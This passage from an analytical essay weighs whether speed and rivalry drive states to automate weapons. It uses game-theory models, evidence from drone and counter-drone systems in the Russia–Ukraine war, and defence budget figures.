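Whether two states face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on the quality of the machine's judgement. If automating alone scores 2.5, the game is a stag hunt, and two states that trust each other can both keep human approval. If better software raises the score past the tipping point of 3, to 3.5 for example, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and each state has a reason to automate even if it trusts the other completely. Engineers who make autonomous weapons more reliable may therefore also make restraint harder to sustain.

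The best reply also depends on how bad the outcome is when both sides automate. If it is a disaster worth 0 to each, a state whose rival has automated does better to keep human approval and accept a payoff of 1. Game theorists call this game Chicken. People who expect mutual automation to end in catastrophe should therefore be less confident of the fourth premise, provided that governments share their expectation and that one side's restraint would prevent the catastrophe. Chicken is still dangerous, because each side wants to convince the other that it will not back down, and one way to do that is to deploy a weapon that nobody can call off.

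A government also has to judge what its rival wants. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The standard advice is to deter greedy states, but a show of strength may frighten an insecure state into arming further. According to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a greedy rival can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because even a state that wants only safety then gains from weakening that rival. But a new weapon is not evidence of greed if it would suit greedy and insecure states equally well, and Glaser thinks it is a mistake to assume the worst.

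Matching a rival can be the right policy even if it leads to an arms race. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argues that a build-up reduces a state's security when it is poorly suited to the state's circumstances. If the circumstances require a build-up, arming is the state's best option, even if it provokes a war. In the one-off prisoner's dilemma above, automating is each state's best reply, although both would benefit from an agreement they could enforce.

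Governments act on their beliefs about the scores, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. Jervis argues that, in terms of technology, Europe before 1914 was close to the safest of the four worlds, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. But leaders thought attack had the advantage, so they behaved as if they lived in the most dangerous one.

Something similar could happen with automation. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects people to overrate a new technology at first and then, after some disappointments, to trust it too little. During the first phase, a general might score automating alone at 4 when it is worth 2.5, and so abandon a stag hunt that both sides could have won. Too little trust would make restraint easier.

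Leaders can also overlook the option that neither side acts. In 1903, a British army memorandum covered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It described the outcomes if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but, as Jervis notes, not if neither did. Robert Work's question about what to do if competitors "go to Terminators" has the same limitation, since it applies only after a rival has automated.

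### One commander's choice

In the games, each state makes a single decision, but in practice a captain chooses a mode for a particular day. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that ten missiles are approaching a group of ships. The defences stop six if the crew has to approve each interception and nine in automatic mode. Each hit does 100 units of harm, so automatic mode prevents 300. It also adds a 5% chance of shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft, which would do 2,000 units of harm, or 100 on average. Automatic mode therefore reduces expected harm by 200, and the captain should switch to it.

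On a peacetime day with a 1% chance of the same attack, the expected saving is only 3. If the risk to other aircraft is unchanged, the expected loss is still 100, so the captain should keep human approval. Automatic mode would be justified on such a day only if the added risk fell from 5% to below 0.15%, or about one day in 670.

With a 5% risk, automatic mode becomes worthwhile when the chance of an attack exceeds one in three. The decision therefore depends heavily on the captain's forecast, and the captain of the Stark got his wrong. It also depends on the value the captain puts on the other aircraft. A value of 2,000 makes a wrongful shootdown as bad as 20 missile hits. If the captain thinks it is as bad as 60, automatic mode is not worthwhile even when the ten missiles are already incoming.

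By this calculation, the captain should make the same choice whether a machine launched the ten missiles or an officer approved each one. The enemy's automation matters only if it changes how many missiles come, how likely they are to come, or how close together they arrive.

An enemy's automation could make automating the captain's best reply. Suppose the enemy's officers need ten minutes to approve ten launches, and the ships' crew can stop nine missiles when they arrive a minute apart. Automatic mode then saves nothing. If the enemy automates its launches and all ten missiles arrive together, the crew stops only six, and automatic mode saves 300. In this example, the fourth premise holds. But the enemy's officers could have achieved the same result by approving all ten launches in advance and timing the missiles to arrive together. The captain is responding to a saturation attack, which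 people can plan without giving up the decision to fire.

### Speed, deterrence and striking first

A captain whose ship is in automatic mode is waiting for an attack, but speed may also tempt a government to start one. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) says a ship that sinks an enemy vessel first "may spare itself a volley of missiles".

Suppose a government expects to lose 100 if its rival attacks first, 40 if it attacks first itself, and nothing if there is no war. Attacking first makes sense only if it thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to attack. If faster weapons let it destroy more of the rival's forces at the start, its loss from attacking first might fall to 20, which would lower that threshold to 20%. If the rival's automatic defences instead raise the loss from attacking first to 80, the threshold rises to 80%. Automation can therefore make a crisis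 more or less dangerous, depending on whether it speeds up the attack or the defence.

Michael Horowitz, who also worked on the aircraft identification experiments, examined this problem in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a talk the research organisation hosted on the same subject focused on two features of autonomous weapons: their potential to speed up operations and to reduce human control over battlefield choices. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz warns that fighting at machine speed can bring quicker defeat as well as quicker victory.

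The fear of a quick defeat matters most for countries with nuclear weapons. Their leaders may worry about losing a conventional war before they have time to make a reasoned decision about using those weapons. Horowitz explains that this worry could push them towards launch on warning (firing when sensors indicate an attack, before anything has landed) or pre-delegation (authorising lower-ranking commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons). Hypersonic missiles could create similar pressure, but Horowitz thinks AI is different because leaders short of time may also defer to a machine they trust too much.

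How strongly a country feels this pressure depends on whether it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz expects countries confident that they could to take fewer risks with automation. The Soviet Union seems to have worried that it could not. By most accounts, its Perimeter system was designed to detect a nuclear attack and, if the General Staff did not respond, pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

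Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt that speed will have these effects. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders dislike limiting their options when a war might escalate. Nuclear powers already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war, so a fast defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. And if software recognises a missile launch sooner, leaders have more time to think. Horowitz thinks there is too little evidence to settle the matter. The reasons for caution are probably strongest for nuclear weapons, where a single mistake could be catastrophic, and less reassuring for a drone that costs a few thousand dollars.

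### Fast but wrong

A faster rival's machines may make worse decisions, which is one argument against matching their speed. An army that quickly shoots at the wrong things wastes ammunition and shows the enemy where it is.

Suppose two headquarters have 100 missiles each, and every missile hits where it is aimed. The first uses a machine that picks 100 targets within a minute, but half of them are decoys. The second uses a human staff that takes an hour and picks only ten decoys. If the targets stay where they are, the first destroys 50 real targets and the second destroys 90. If 60% of the real targets drive away within the hour, the second destroys only 36. The slower headquarters does better as long as fewer than about 44% of the real targets move in that time.

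This assumes that missiles are scarce and that the human staff survives the hour. If the side using the machine has plenty of cheap drones, it can waste some on decoys. If the two headquarters are targeting each other, the slower one may be destroyed before it can use its better list. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) argues more generally that short reaction times could turn the people who approve or supervise shots into liabilities.

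The objection is weakest for point defence, where a correct decision that comes too late is useless, and much stronger when a commander is choosing targets that will still be there tomorrow. A state whose rival has automated those choices can keep its own staff making them while it sees how well the rival's machines perform.

Whether a state can safely delay automating depends on how long it expects the war to last. Jervis observes that states that expect short wars arm early and react strongly, because the fighting would be over before new weapons reached the army. In a long war, a state that misjudged its rival's machines has time to copy them.

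## Faster drones and automated defences in the war in Ukraine

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with jet-powered drones, and in October 2026 Ukraine reported that AI-aimed guns had shot some of them down. This is the best recent test of the third premise, that defenders automate because human approval takes too long, and of the fourth, that one side's automation gives the other side a reason to automate. Both armies are also testing attack drones that pick their own targets, but mostly for reasons other than speed.

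### From propellers to jets

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed drone that flies to a target and explodes on impact. Russia makes its own versions, called Geran. The ordinary model has a propeller and flies at about 180 km/h, slow enough for soldiers with machine guns on pickup trucks to hit it. Russia compensates by launching drones in large numbers. It launched 63,000 attack drones in the first nine months of 2026, or about 230 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret*. In May 2025, more than three years into the full-scale invasion, Kabachynskyi's *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones?* put the total for the war so far at just over 45,000.

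Propeller-driven interceptor drones became one of Ukraine's main defences. Russia then fitted its Geran (Shahed) drones with jet engines, which allowed them to outrun the interceptors, as bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine puts its first home-built jet drone-hunter into service* explains. The jet-powered drones can reach 600 km/h, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Can Hit 600 KM/H*. That agrees with Meduza's *Kyiv starts installing turrets to defend against jet-powered drones* (2026), which reports that they fly at three to four times the speed of ordinary models.

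President Volodymyr Zelensky said on October 4 that Ukraine was intercepting 85–92% of ordinary Shahed-type drones but only 50–70% of jet-powered ones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Kyiv Rolls Out 12+ .50-Cal Turrets to Hunt Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones*. Vladimir Putin had said in late September that Ukraine had no "antidote" to the jet-powered drones.

### The Sky Sentinel turret

Ukraine's automated defences against drones include Sky Sentinel, a heavy machine-gun turret that does much the same job as a ship's Phalanx but is far smaller and cheaper. A radar gives the turret an object's approximate position. The turret's camera finds the object, and software checks that it isn't a bird, calculates its speed and course, and aims ahead of it, allowing for the wind. The gun then fires a burst of ordinary bullets into the drone's path. Engineers told Kabachynskyi that one millimetre of looseness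 in the mount can shift the shot by several dozen metres.

The turret's main weakness is its range. Yurii Ihnat, the air force's spokesman, put it at "about one kilometre plus" and said the turret needs good conditions and a suitable angle (Ayobami, 2026, *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*). The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) adds that bad weather is a problem. A gun with a range of 1 km covers about 3 square kilometres, so twelve cover about 38 of Kyiv's roughly 840 square kilometres, or less than 5%. The developers estimate that a city needs 10 to 30 turrets, which makes sense only if each guards a particular site, such as a bridge or a power station.

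A turret costs about $150,000 and a jet-powered Geran drone between $100,000 and $200,000, so a turret that shoots down two of them has probably destroyed drones worth more than itself. It also saves scarce anti-aircraft missiles.

Official counts of the turrets differ widely. Zelensky spoke of more than 12 in Kyiv and eight more for the surrounding region. About a week later, the defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, said that Ukraine had hundreds. His figure covers the whole country, including regions that had received turrets earlier. Lrytas' *Žaidimas keičiasi* (2026) reports that a batch of Sky Sentinels went to the Sumy region in August. Khmara's figure also covers large-calibre turrets in general, and some Ukrainian turrets, such as the ShaBlia and the Maestro mentioned by ITC.ua, are remote-controlled guns. The number that can fire by themselves may therefore be much smaller.

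The results are also uncertain. Ihnat said that the turrets had shot down several jets, including the larger and faster Geran-5, and admitted to Defense Express that he had doubted they could (*Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*). By the end of October, the Defence Ministry was crediting turrets with shooting down dozens of drones over Kyiv in a month, and turrets in a private project with more than 60 targets. But *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv* (Vivdych, 2026) points out that the ministry had given the same figure two weeks earlier for all private air-defence teams. Either way, Russia launches about 7,000 drones a month at the whole country, so the turrets stop only a small share.

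### Six seconds in range

A drone that flies straight at a turret crosses the last kilometre in 20 seconds at 180 km/h and in 6 seconds at 600 km/h. The Defence Ministry is already preparing for drones that fly at about 800 km/h. The table uses assumed times of five seconds for an operator to approve a target, as in the earlier ship example, and roughly 1.7 seconds for a bullet to fly 1 km.

| Drone's speed | Time to cross 1 km | Time left to shoot after approval | Distance the drone flies before the bullet arrives |
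|---|---|---|---|
| 180 km/h | 20 s | 15 s | 85 m |
| 600 km/h | 6 s | 1 s | 280 m |
| 800 km/h | 4.5 s | none | 380 m |

The last column shows why software aims the guns. To hit a jet drone crossing a kilometre away, a gunner would have to aim 280 metres ahead of it. The slower drones were already hard to aim at. ITC.ua wrote that even the best operator reacts too slowly to hit a small drone against the night sky.

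The third column strongly supports the third premise only if the operator starts to think when the drone comes within range of the gun. A radar can usually follow a drone long before that, so the operator could approve a target while it is only a dot on the radar, and the gun could fire when the drone arrives. From 10 km away, an ordinary drone takes three minutes to come into range and a jet takes 54 seconds. In 54 seconds an operator could approve about ten targets, and a single turret is unlikely to face ten jets at once.

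This fails if the drone flies so low that the radar finds it late. A jet that first appears 2 km away leaves the operator only six seconds before it is in range. However, drones do not always attack at full speed. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a reserve air force officer, said in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) that a drone aimed at a bridge in Kyiv had slowed down so that its operator or guidance system could steer it into the target. A drone flying at 400 km/h takes 9 seconds to cover the last kilometre.

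Khrapchynskyi also said that the Gepard, a German anti-aircraft tank from the 1970s, had proved very effective against the jets. Its radar and computer aim the guns, and a gunner fires them. Speed is therefore a strong reason to automate aiming, but a much weaker reason to stop requiring human approval to fire.

### Who decides to fire

Ihnat told the news agency AFP that the turrets use AI "to eliminate the human factor". Kabachynskyi wrote in 2025 that Sky Sentinel detects, aims and fires "all on its own". But in October 2026, UNITED24 Media described an operator who "simply monitors the system" while the turret aims.

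The turret most likely fires by itself unless a human vetoes the shot, which would make these accounts consistent. According to Defense Express, Ihnat said automation was meant to reduce human error and speed up reactions, which is compatible with having someone on watch. But none of these accounts describes the operator's controls, and the operator might still have to press a button before the first shot.

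In another Ukrainian turret, the AI finds and tracks the drone and calculates its path, and the operator confirms the shot by pressing a button. According to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* (2026), more than ten units were in use at the front by May. Their targets are mostly small drones. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, which gives the operator enough time to confirm the shot.

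The turret with slow targets needs approval, and the one with fast targets probably does not, as we would expect from the third premise. The dates fit less well, because Sky Sentinel was already in combat testing in May 2025, and had shot down four ordinary Shaheds, well before Russia began using jet drones heavily. Its designers originally built it because large attacks exhausted crews and used up expensive missiles. The jet drones later gave Ukraine a reason to put the turrets in Kyiv.

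Automatic fire is also easier to accept over Kyiv than over most cities, because Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022. Ukrainian interceptor drones still fly in the same airspace as the turrets' targets, however, and they are small and may be chasing the same drone that a turret is tracking. Officials have told residents to stay away from windows while the turrets are firing, though Khrapchynskyi points out that wreckage falls after any interception.

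### Interceptor drones

Interceptor drones chase an attacking drone and ram it or explode beside it. In one year, Ukraine produced 100,000 of them, and more than 60% of their missions succeed, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine. Shooting down a Shahed this way costs less than 4% as much as using a Western missile. An air force commander cited by UNITED24 Media said interceptor drones accounted for 30% of the air targets Ukraine destroyed.

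Most interceptors need a skilled pilot, who flies by video, often in the dark, and can chase only one target at a time. If a chase takes ten minutes, ten pilots can chase at most 60 drones an hour, and Russia can send hundreds in one night. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* says this workload puts a hard limit on the number of interceptions, and explains that one operator can handle several interceptors if they steer themselves at the end of the chase.

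Ukraine has tested an automated interceptor system in combat in the Kharkiv region. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors*, the system automates 95% of the work, from launching the interceptor to destroying the Shahed drone. The operator still selects the target and orders the attack.

A planned system called ALITA would go further. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy is building it as a battery of 64 interceptors, and people would have to act only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), which adds "For now." If each approval takes five seconds, one operator would need 5 minutes and 20 seconds to approve 64 targets. Ordinary Gerans fly 16 km in that time and jets fly 53 km, so approval is feasible if the radar detects the drones far enough away. But if all 64 interceptors reach their targets together and each needs approval only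 at that point, one person cannot keep up. The designer could keep the human decision by adding operators or asking for approval earlier, or remove it by dropping the approval step.

Remote control, like automation, can get more out of a limited number of pilots. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Litavr just intercepted Shahed in way nobody had before* describes a pilot who destroyed a Shahed while far from the interceptor's launch site. Pilots in a quiet region could in principle help defend a region under attack. But the Litavr interceptor's top speed is 350 km/h, so it can catch an ordinary Geran but not a jet-powered one.

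Ukraine has mostly responded to jet-powered Shaheds by looking for faster interceptors. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Has 4 Drone Killers for Jet-Powered Shaheds* reports field tests of four designs, and Ukraine also uses F-16 fighters and is developing a small missile. One unit launched five Bars interceptors and destroyed five targets. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because an interceptor that works 60% of the time would still hit five out of five targets in about one of every 13 such trials.

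### Jamming

The attacking side has a different reason to automate, which is that its drones can lose contact with their pilots. Most small attack drones send video to a pilot and receive steering commands by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies and drowns out both. Even without a jammer, hills and buildings can block the signal as the drone descends, so the pilot may lose contact just before the hit. According to AP, Russia and Ukraine are in "an intensifying race" to deploy more automated systems, centred on the ability to keep working under electronic attack.

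Lock-on, used in drones such as the Switchblade, is the most common remedy for a failed link. It steers the drone into a target the pilot has already marked, whether that is a speeding car or a parked truck.

Some drones avoid jamming by unrolling a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, which carries the video and commands in place of a radio signal. The pilot stays in control throughout the flight. The cable can snag and limits where the drone can fly, but it gives armies a way to counter jamming without automating the drone.

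Ukraine introduced the turret with the confirmation button to counter these cable-guided drones. Jammers cannot stop the drones, so Ukraine has to shoot them down, and software aims better than a soldier. In this case, Ukraine automated part of its defence because Russian pilots had found a way to keep control of their drones, which is almost the opposite of what the fourth premise describes.

### The test near Chasiv Yar

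Ukraine may have been the first to let drones kill people without human oversight. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist in June 2026 that, two years earlier, Ukrainian forces had tested ten quadcopters by sending them to the front near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and switching them to "Terminator mode". The drones searched for targets and attacked any they recognised, with no connection to an operator and no video feed. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones then inspected the area and reportedly found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

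The only source for the story is a man who makes drones and has an interest in showing that they work. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The drones sent no video, so nobody watched them hit anything, and other weapons could have killed the soldiers because that part of the front was heavily contested. The test quite plausibly took place, but its results are much less certain.

Even if the account is accurate, the test appears to have been a one-off. One academic whom New Scientist consulted inferred that it must have shown that keeping people in the loop works better. That is speculative, since the army might have stopped for legal or political reasons. But the army had this option in 2024 and seems not to have adopted it widely, despite the continuing pressure of war.

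### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for a Russian case is better. On July 6, 2026, a drone exploded at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The drone, a cheap fixed-wing Molniya, was flying in a group of about six. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, lists the reasons to think no human was guiding it. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. They carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell these in Russia, but they are available from resellers, as Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. The computer in the drone that struck the petrol station was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could see the terrain images it navigated by and the kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

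The experts and officials were Ukrainian, and their country has an interest in the case. They showed the reporters two similar drones, but the published article does not include the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The missing antennas are still strong evidence, because a drone without an antenna or a cable cannot receive orders in flight.

*Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station, where it was to choose its own target. The target was apparently a propane tank. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. The drone is autonomous under the ICRC's definition. The Pentagon's definition is harder to apply, because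 the tanks at one petrol station could arguably be a "specific target group" that the operators had selected.

Speed cannot explain this automation, because a propane tank does not move and Russia could have hit it that day or the next. Russia has not explained its reasons, but the likely one is that a drone without a radio cannot be jammed and emits no signal that would reveal its approach. It also needs no pilot during the flight, which makes it easier to launch in waves, as Russia did. If avoiding jamming was the main reason, a person could still have chosen a specific tank from a photograph before the launch, and the drone would have needed software only to find it.

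### Ukraine's policy on human control

Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian Defence Ministry's AI centre, denies that the country is developing fully autonomous weapons and says that a person makes the final decision, according to Euromaidan Press. Sources disagree on the exact rule. Gerald Mako writes in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an interception. That can hardly be a general rule, because the Defence Ministry advertises interceptors that use AI in that stage. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on drones that target people in the final stage without human control.

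The narrower version of the rule would allow Sky Sentinel, whose targets are drones, even if it fires by itself. The Pentagon similarly exempts defences that select only "materiel targets". The quadcopter test would break the rule if the rule was in force in 2024, which is doubtful. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, told Nover in early 2025 that Ukraine had no regulation limiting military AI, only a white paper without legal force (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*).

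Bondar said the reason for the restraint was practical. Every branch of the armed forces had told her that it did not yet trust the technology. In one case, software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, but commanders concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. This resembles the stag hunt in the previous section, where automating alone is a bad choice because the machine has poor judgement. Such restraint may not last once the software improves.

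It already shows signs of weakening. Officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said that the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rules. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. There have been no reports of deaths from those tests. The tests are hard to reconcile with the claim that Ukraine isn't building fully autonomous weapons, unless someone can still stop the attack.

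### How much of the automation speed explains

The table sorts these cases by their most likely cause. The causes of the two attacks without a link are partly guesswork.

| Case | Main cause | Other causes | Who makes the final choice of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Sentinel | Speed, which makes aiming hard | Cost, large attacks, too few crews | Machine, probably with a human veto |
| Front-line turret | Drones that jammers cannot stop | Speed, which makes aiming hard | Human, by approval |
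| Self-steering interceptors | Too few pilots | Cost, speed | Human |
| ALITA | Too few pilots | Cost | Human, at the last step |
| Attack drones with lock-on | Jamming | Too few skilled pilots | Human |
| Quadcopters, 2024 | Probably jamming | Possibly too few pilots | Machine |
| Zaporizhzhia drones, 2026 | Probably jamming | Too few pilots, cost | Machine, at a site chosen by people |

Speed is the main cause in only one of the seven cases. It contributes in two more by making manual aiming or steering difficult. The machine makes the final choice in three cases, but speed can explain this only for Sky Sentinel. Even there, an operator with a good radar would usually have time to approve the target in advance.

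Counting cases can mislead, because some matter more than others and any one cause can become more common. At 800 km/h, a drone that first appears 2 km away would leave an operator 4.5 seconds before it comes into range. If Russia sends many such drones at low altitude, speed alone might justify automatic fire around important sites. This would support the third premise, but only for point defence.

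### Answering weapons or answering autonomy

The fourth premise is that one side automates because the other has. Ukraine's turrets don't fit this premise, because a Geran flying at 600 km/h is equally hard to hit whether it follows fixed coordinates, is flown by a pilot or chooses its own target. Russia's jet engines don't fit it either, since many of the interceptors they were meant to outrun had human pilots. Both countries were responding to how fast, cheap and numerous the other's weapons were.

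The attack drones come closer to a race in autonomy, but the dates give little reason to think that one side was copying the other. Ukraine says that Russia began testing its autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia in May 2026, a month before Kokhanovskyy's story became public. Russian intelligence may have known about the quadcopters earlier, but the other side's jammers already gave each side enough reason to develop autonomous drones.

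Speed does matter in command decisions. Ukraine's AI centre wants software to process battlefield data faster than the enemy can, so that commanders decide sooner. In Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026), a senior Ukrainian military official also expects AI to speed up decisions. This is the competition in decision speed that Scharre and Work feared, though Ukraine's stated aim so far is to help people decide faster rather than to replace them.

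Mako thinks the pressure to automate defences will grow. He argues that if one side fields swarms that attack without human approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences. This could happen indirectly, because drones that need no pilots can arrive in larger numbers and have no radio link to jam. The defender then has to shoot down more of them, which makes automated guns more attractive. Cable-guided drones have already had part of this effect with pilots in full control, so the attacker's autonomy would add to the pressure without being its only source.

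The talks about relaxing Ukraine's rules could provide better evidence of matching. If Ukraine would otherwise have kept its ban on drones attacking people without human approval, but drops it because Russia is using such drones, that would be a much clearer case of matching automation than anything in the war so far. A decision to drop the ban because software has become more reliable or Russian jamming has got worse would be weak evidence of matching.

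## Whether states are in an autonomous weapons arms race

Russia and Ukraine are at war, so they would be building drones as fast as they could even if neither had automated anything. Countries at peace have more choice about what to buy, so their budgets, and the reasons they give for them, are better evidence on whether states are arming because of each other's autonomous weapons. Whether such a buildup counts as an arms race depends partly on how the term is defined.

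### Three meanings of "arms race"

The strictest definition comes from the political scientist Michael Wallace, whose 1979 article "Arms Races and Escalation" is the basis for the test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. For Wallace, an arms race requires two or more states whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry, not domestic politics. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and base their policies largely on each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and arms race growth at above 10%, sometimes as high as 25%. Spending doubles in about 14 years at 5% growth and in about three years at 25%.

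In a looser sense, two states are in an arms race if both are modernising their forces while watching what the other does. Politicians and journalists often use the term this way, but it fits almost any two neighbouring states that distrust each other. Every major army bought radios and lorries between the world wars, for example, and few people would call those purchases an arms race.

Biologists use "arms race" in a third sense. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs applied the term in 1979 to predators and prey that evolve in response to each other. If cheetahs and gazelles both become faster, the cheetahs may catch no more gazelles than before. Dawkins and Krebs also noted that the pressure is often unequal, since a rabbit that is too slow dies, while a fox that is too slow only misses a meal. The pressure is similarly unequal in missile defence, where a ship that reacts too slowly may lose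 its crew, but an attacker whose strike fails loses only a missile. This may help explain why ships' defences were among the first weapons to fire automatically.

This third kind of arms race can occur without growing budgets. A navy that keeps replacing its defences because missiles keep getting faster is in such a race even if it spends the same amount every year.

### Scharre's case against an AI arms race

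Scharre applied Wallace's test in 2021 and concluded that there was no AI arms race. He accepted that the United States and China were comparable rivals that paid close attention to each other, but gave two reasons why their competition in AI did not qualify.

One reason to doubt that states are in an AI arms race is that AI is not a weapon. Scharre compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which armies use for many purposes. Another is that military spending on AI was small. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7% of its budget. Private companies spent much more, but mostly not on weapons.

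Neither reason fully applies to autonomous weapons. They are weapons, whether or not AI is one, and some, such as the early versions of Phalanx, contain no modern AI. An estimate of AI research therefore leaves out much of what a country spends on autonomous weapons and includes a lot of unrelated software.

Scharre himself was worried about the competition in speed, which he considers an arms race only in the biological sense. Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions, and American scholars have called much the same idea "hyperwar". So scholars in both countries have at least imagined the outcome that the argument from speed predicts.

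Scharre has also described the wider competition as a contest to adopt AI. The 2021 article compares it to industrialisation. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by only 7% in Russia, and the balance of military power shifted accordingly. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre says countries compete over data, computing power, talent and institutions. Institutions matter because a country can have excellent technology and still fail to use it.

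The Pentagon announced its Replicator programme in 2023 as a way to field large numbers of cheap drones against China, but the programme had no permanent home or steady funding, according to Defense One. By its August 2025 deadline, it had fielded hundreds of drones rather than the promised thousands, DroneXL (2026) reports. Late that year, the Pentagon folded it into a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG).

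### What the American budget counts

The budget figures have grown a great deal since Scharre wrote. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon gave autonomy its own section in the budget for the first time and asked for $13.4 billion. The Pentagon's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget* lists $9.4 billion for aerial vehicles, $1.7 billion for surface vessels, $210 million for ground vehicles and $1.2 billion for software. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* reports another $734 million for underwater systems.

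Most of this money was probably not for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon assembled the total from 348 separate budget lines and included remotely operated vehicles (Sherman, 2025, *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*). The total covers drones that a pilot flies by video, as well as unarmed drones that refuel other aircraft.

For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gives the breakdown.

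| Part of the 2027 request | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against unmanned systems | 14.4 |
| Logistics under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy (machines that work together) | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

The DAWG's budget would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, mostly because of a change in who oversees the money. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings all unmanned efforts together for the first time, including training and maintenance. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) called the rise apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

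The previous year's $13.4 billion is a better baseline, and it makes the increase fourfold. Even this estimate is too high, because the $13.4 billion left out defences against drones, for which the Pentagon had requested a separate $3.1 billion, and probably most of the logistics. Without those two items, the 2027 request is $25.7 billion, a little less than double the previous year's figure. The true increase may be somewhat larger, since a further $21 billion covers, among other things, drones that will fly alongside fighter jets, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026).

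The $4.5 billion for machines that work together is the part that most clearly pays for autonomy. It is 0.3% of the $1.5 trillion defence request, less than the 0.7% that Scharre thought too small for an arms race in 2021. The two figures count different things, but the comparison shows how much the case for an arms race depends on whether one counts drones or the software that lets them choose targets.

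Congress also has to provide the money. According to Defense One, more than $53 billion of the DAWG's request depends on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) would give the DAWG $1 billion, roughly the part of the request that does not depend on reconciliation.

In mid-October, two weeks into the fiscal year, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion in reconciliation money, probably for much the same purposes. He called it a one-time investment that would increase the stockpile of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions. Republican senators had already cast doubt on another reconciliation bill in June, according to *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026).

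### What other countries spend

No other major military power publishes a figure comparable to the American one. The table gives SIPRI's estimate of each country's inflation-adjusted growth in total military spending in 2024, and the information that comes closest to a figure for autonomy.

| Country | Growth in military spending, 2024 | Nearest figure for autonomy | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
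| China | 7% | At least $1.6 billion a year | Military purchases of AI for any purpose |
| Russia | 38% | 1.4 million drones planned for 2024 | Drones of all kinds |
| Germany | 28% | None comparable | |
| Britain | 3% | More than £4 billion over several years | Drones and other uncrewed systems |
| Turkey | 12% | $1.8 billion in 2024 | One company's exports, mostly piloted drones |
| Israel | 65% | About $3 billion in 2022 | Export contracts for drones |
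| India | 2% | $234 million over three years | Subsidies for makers of civil and military drones |

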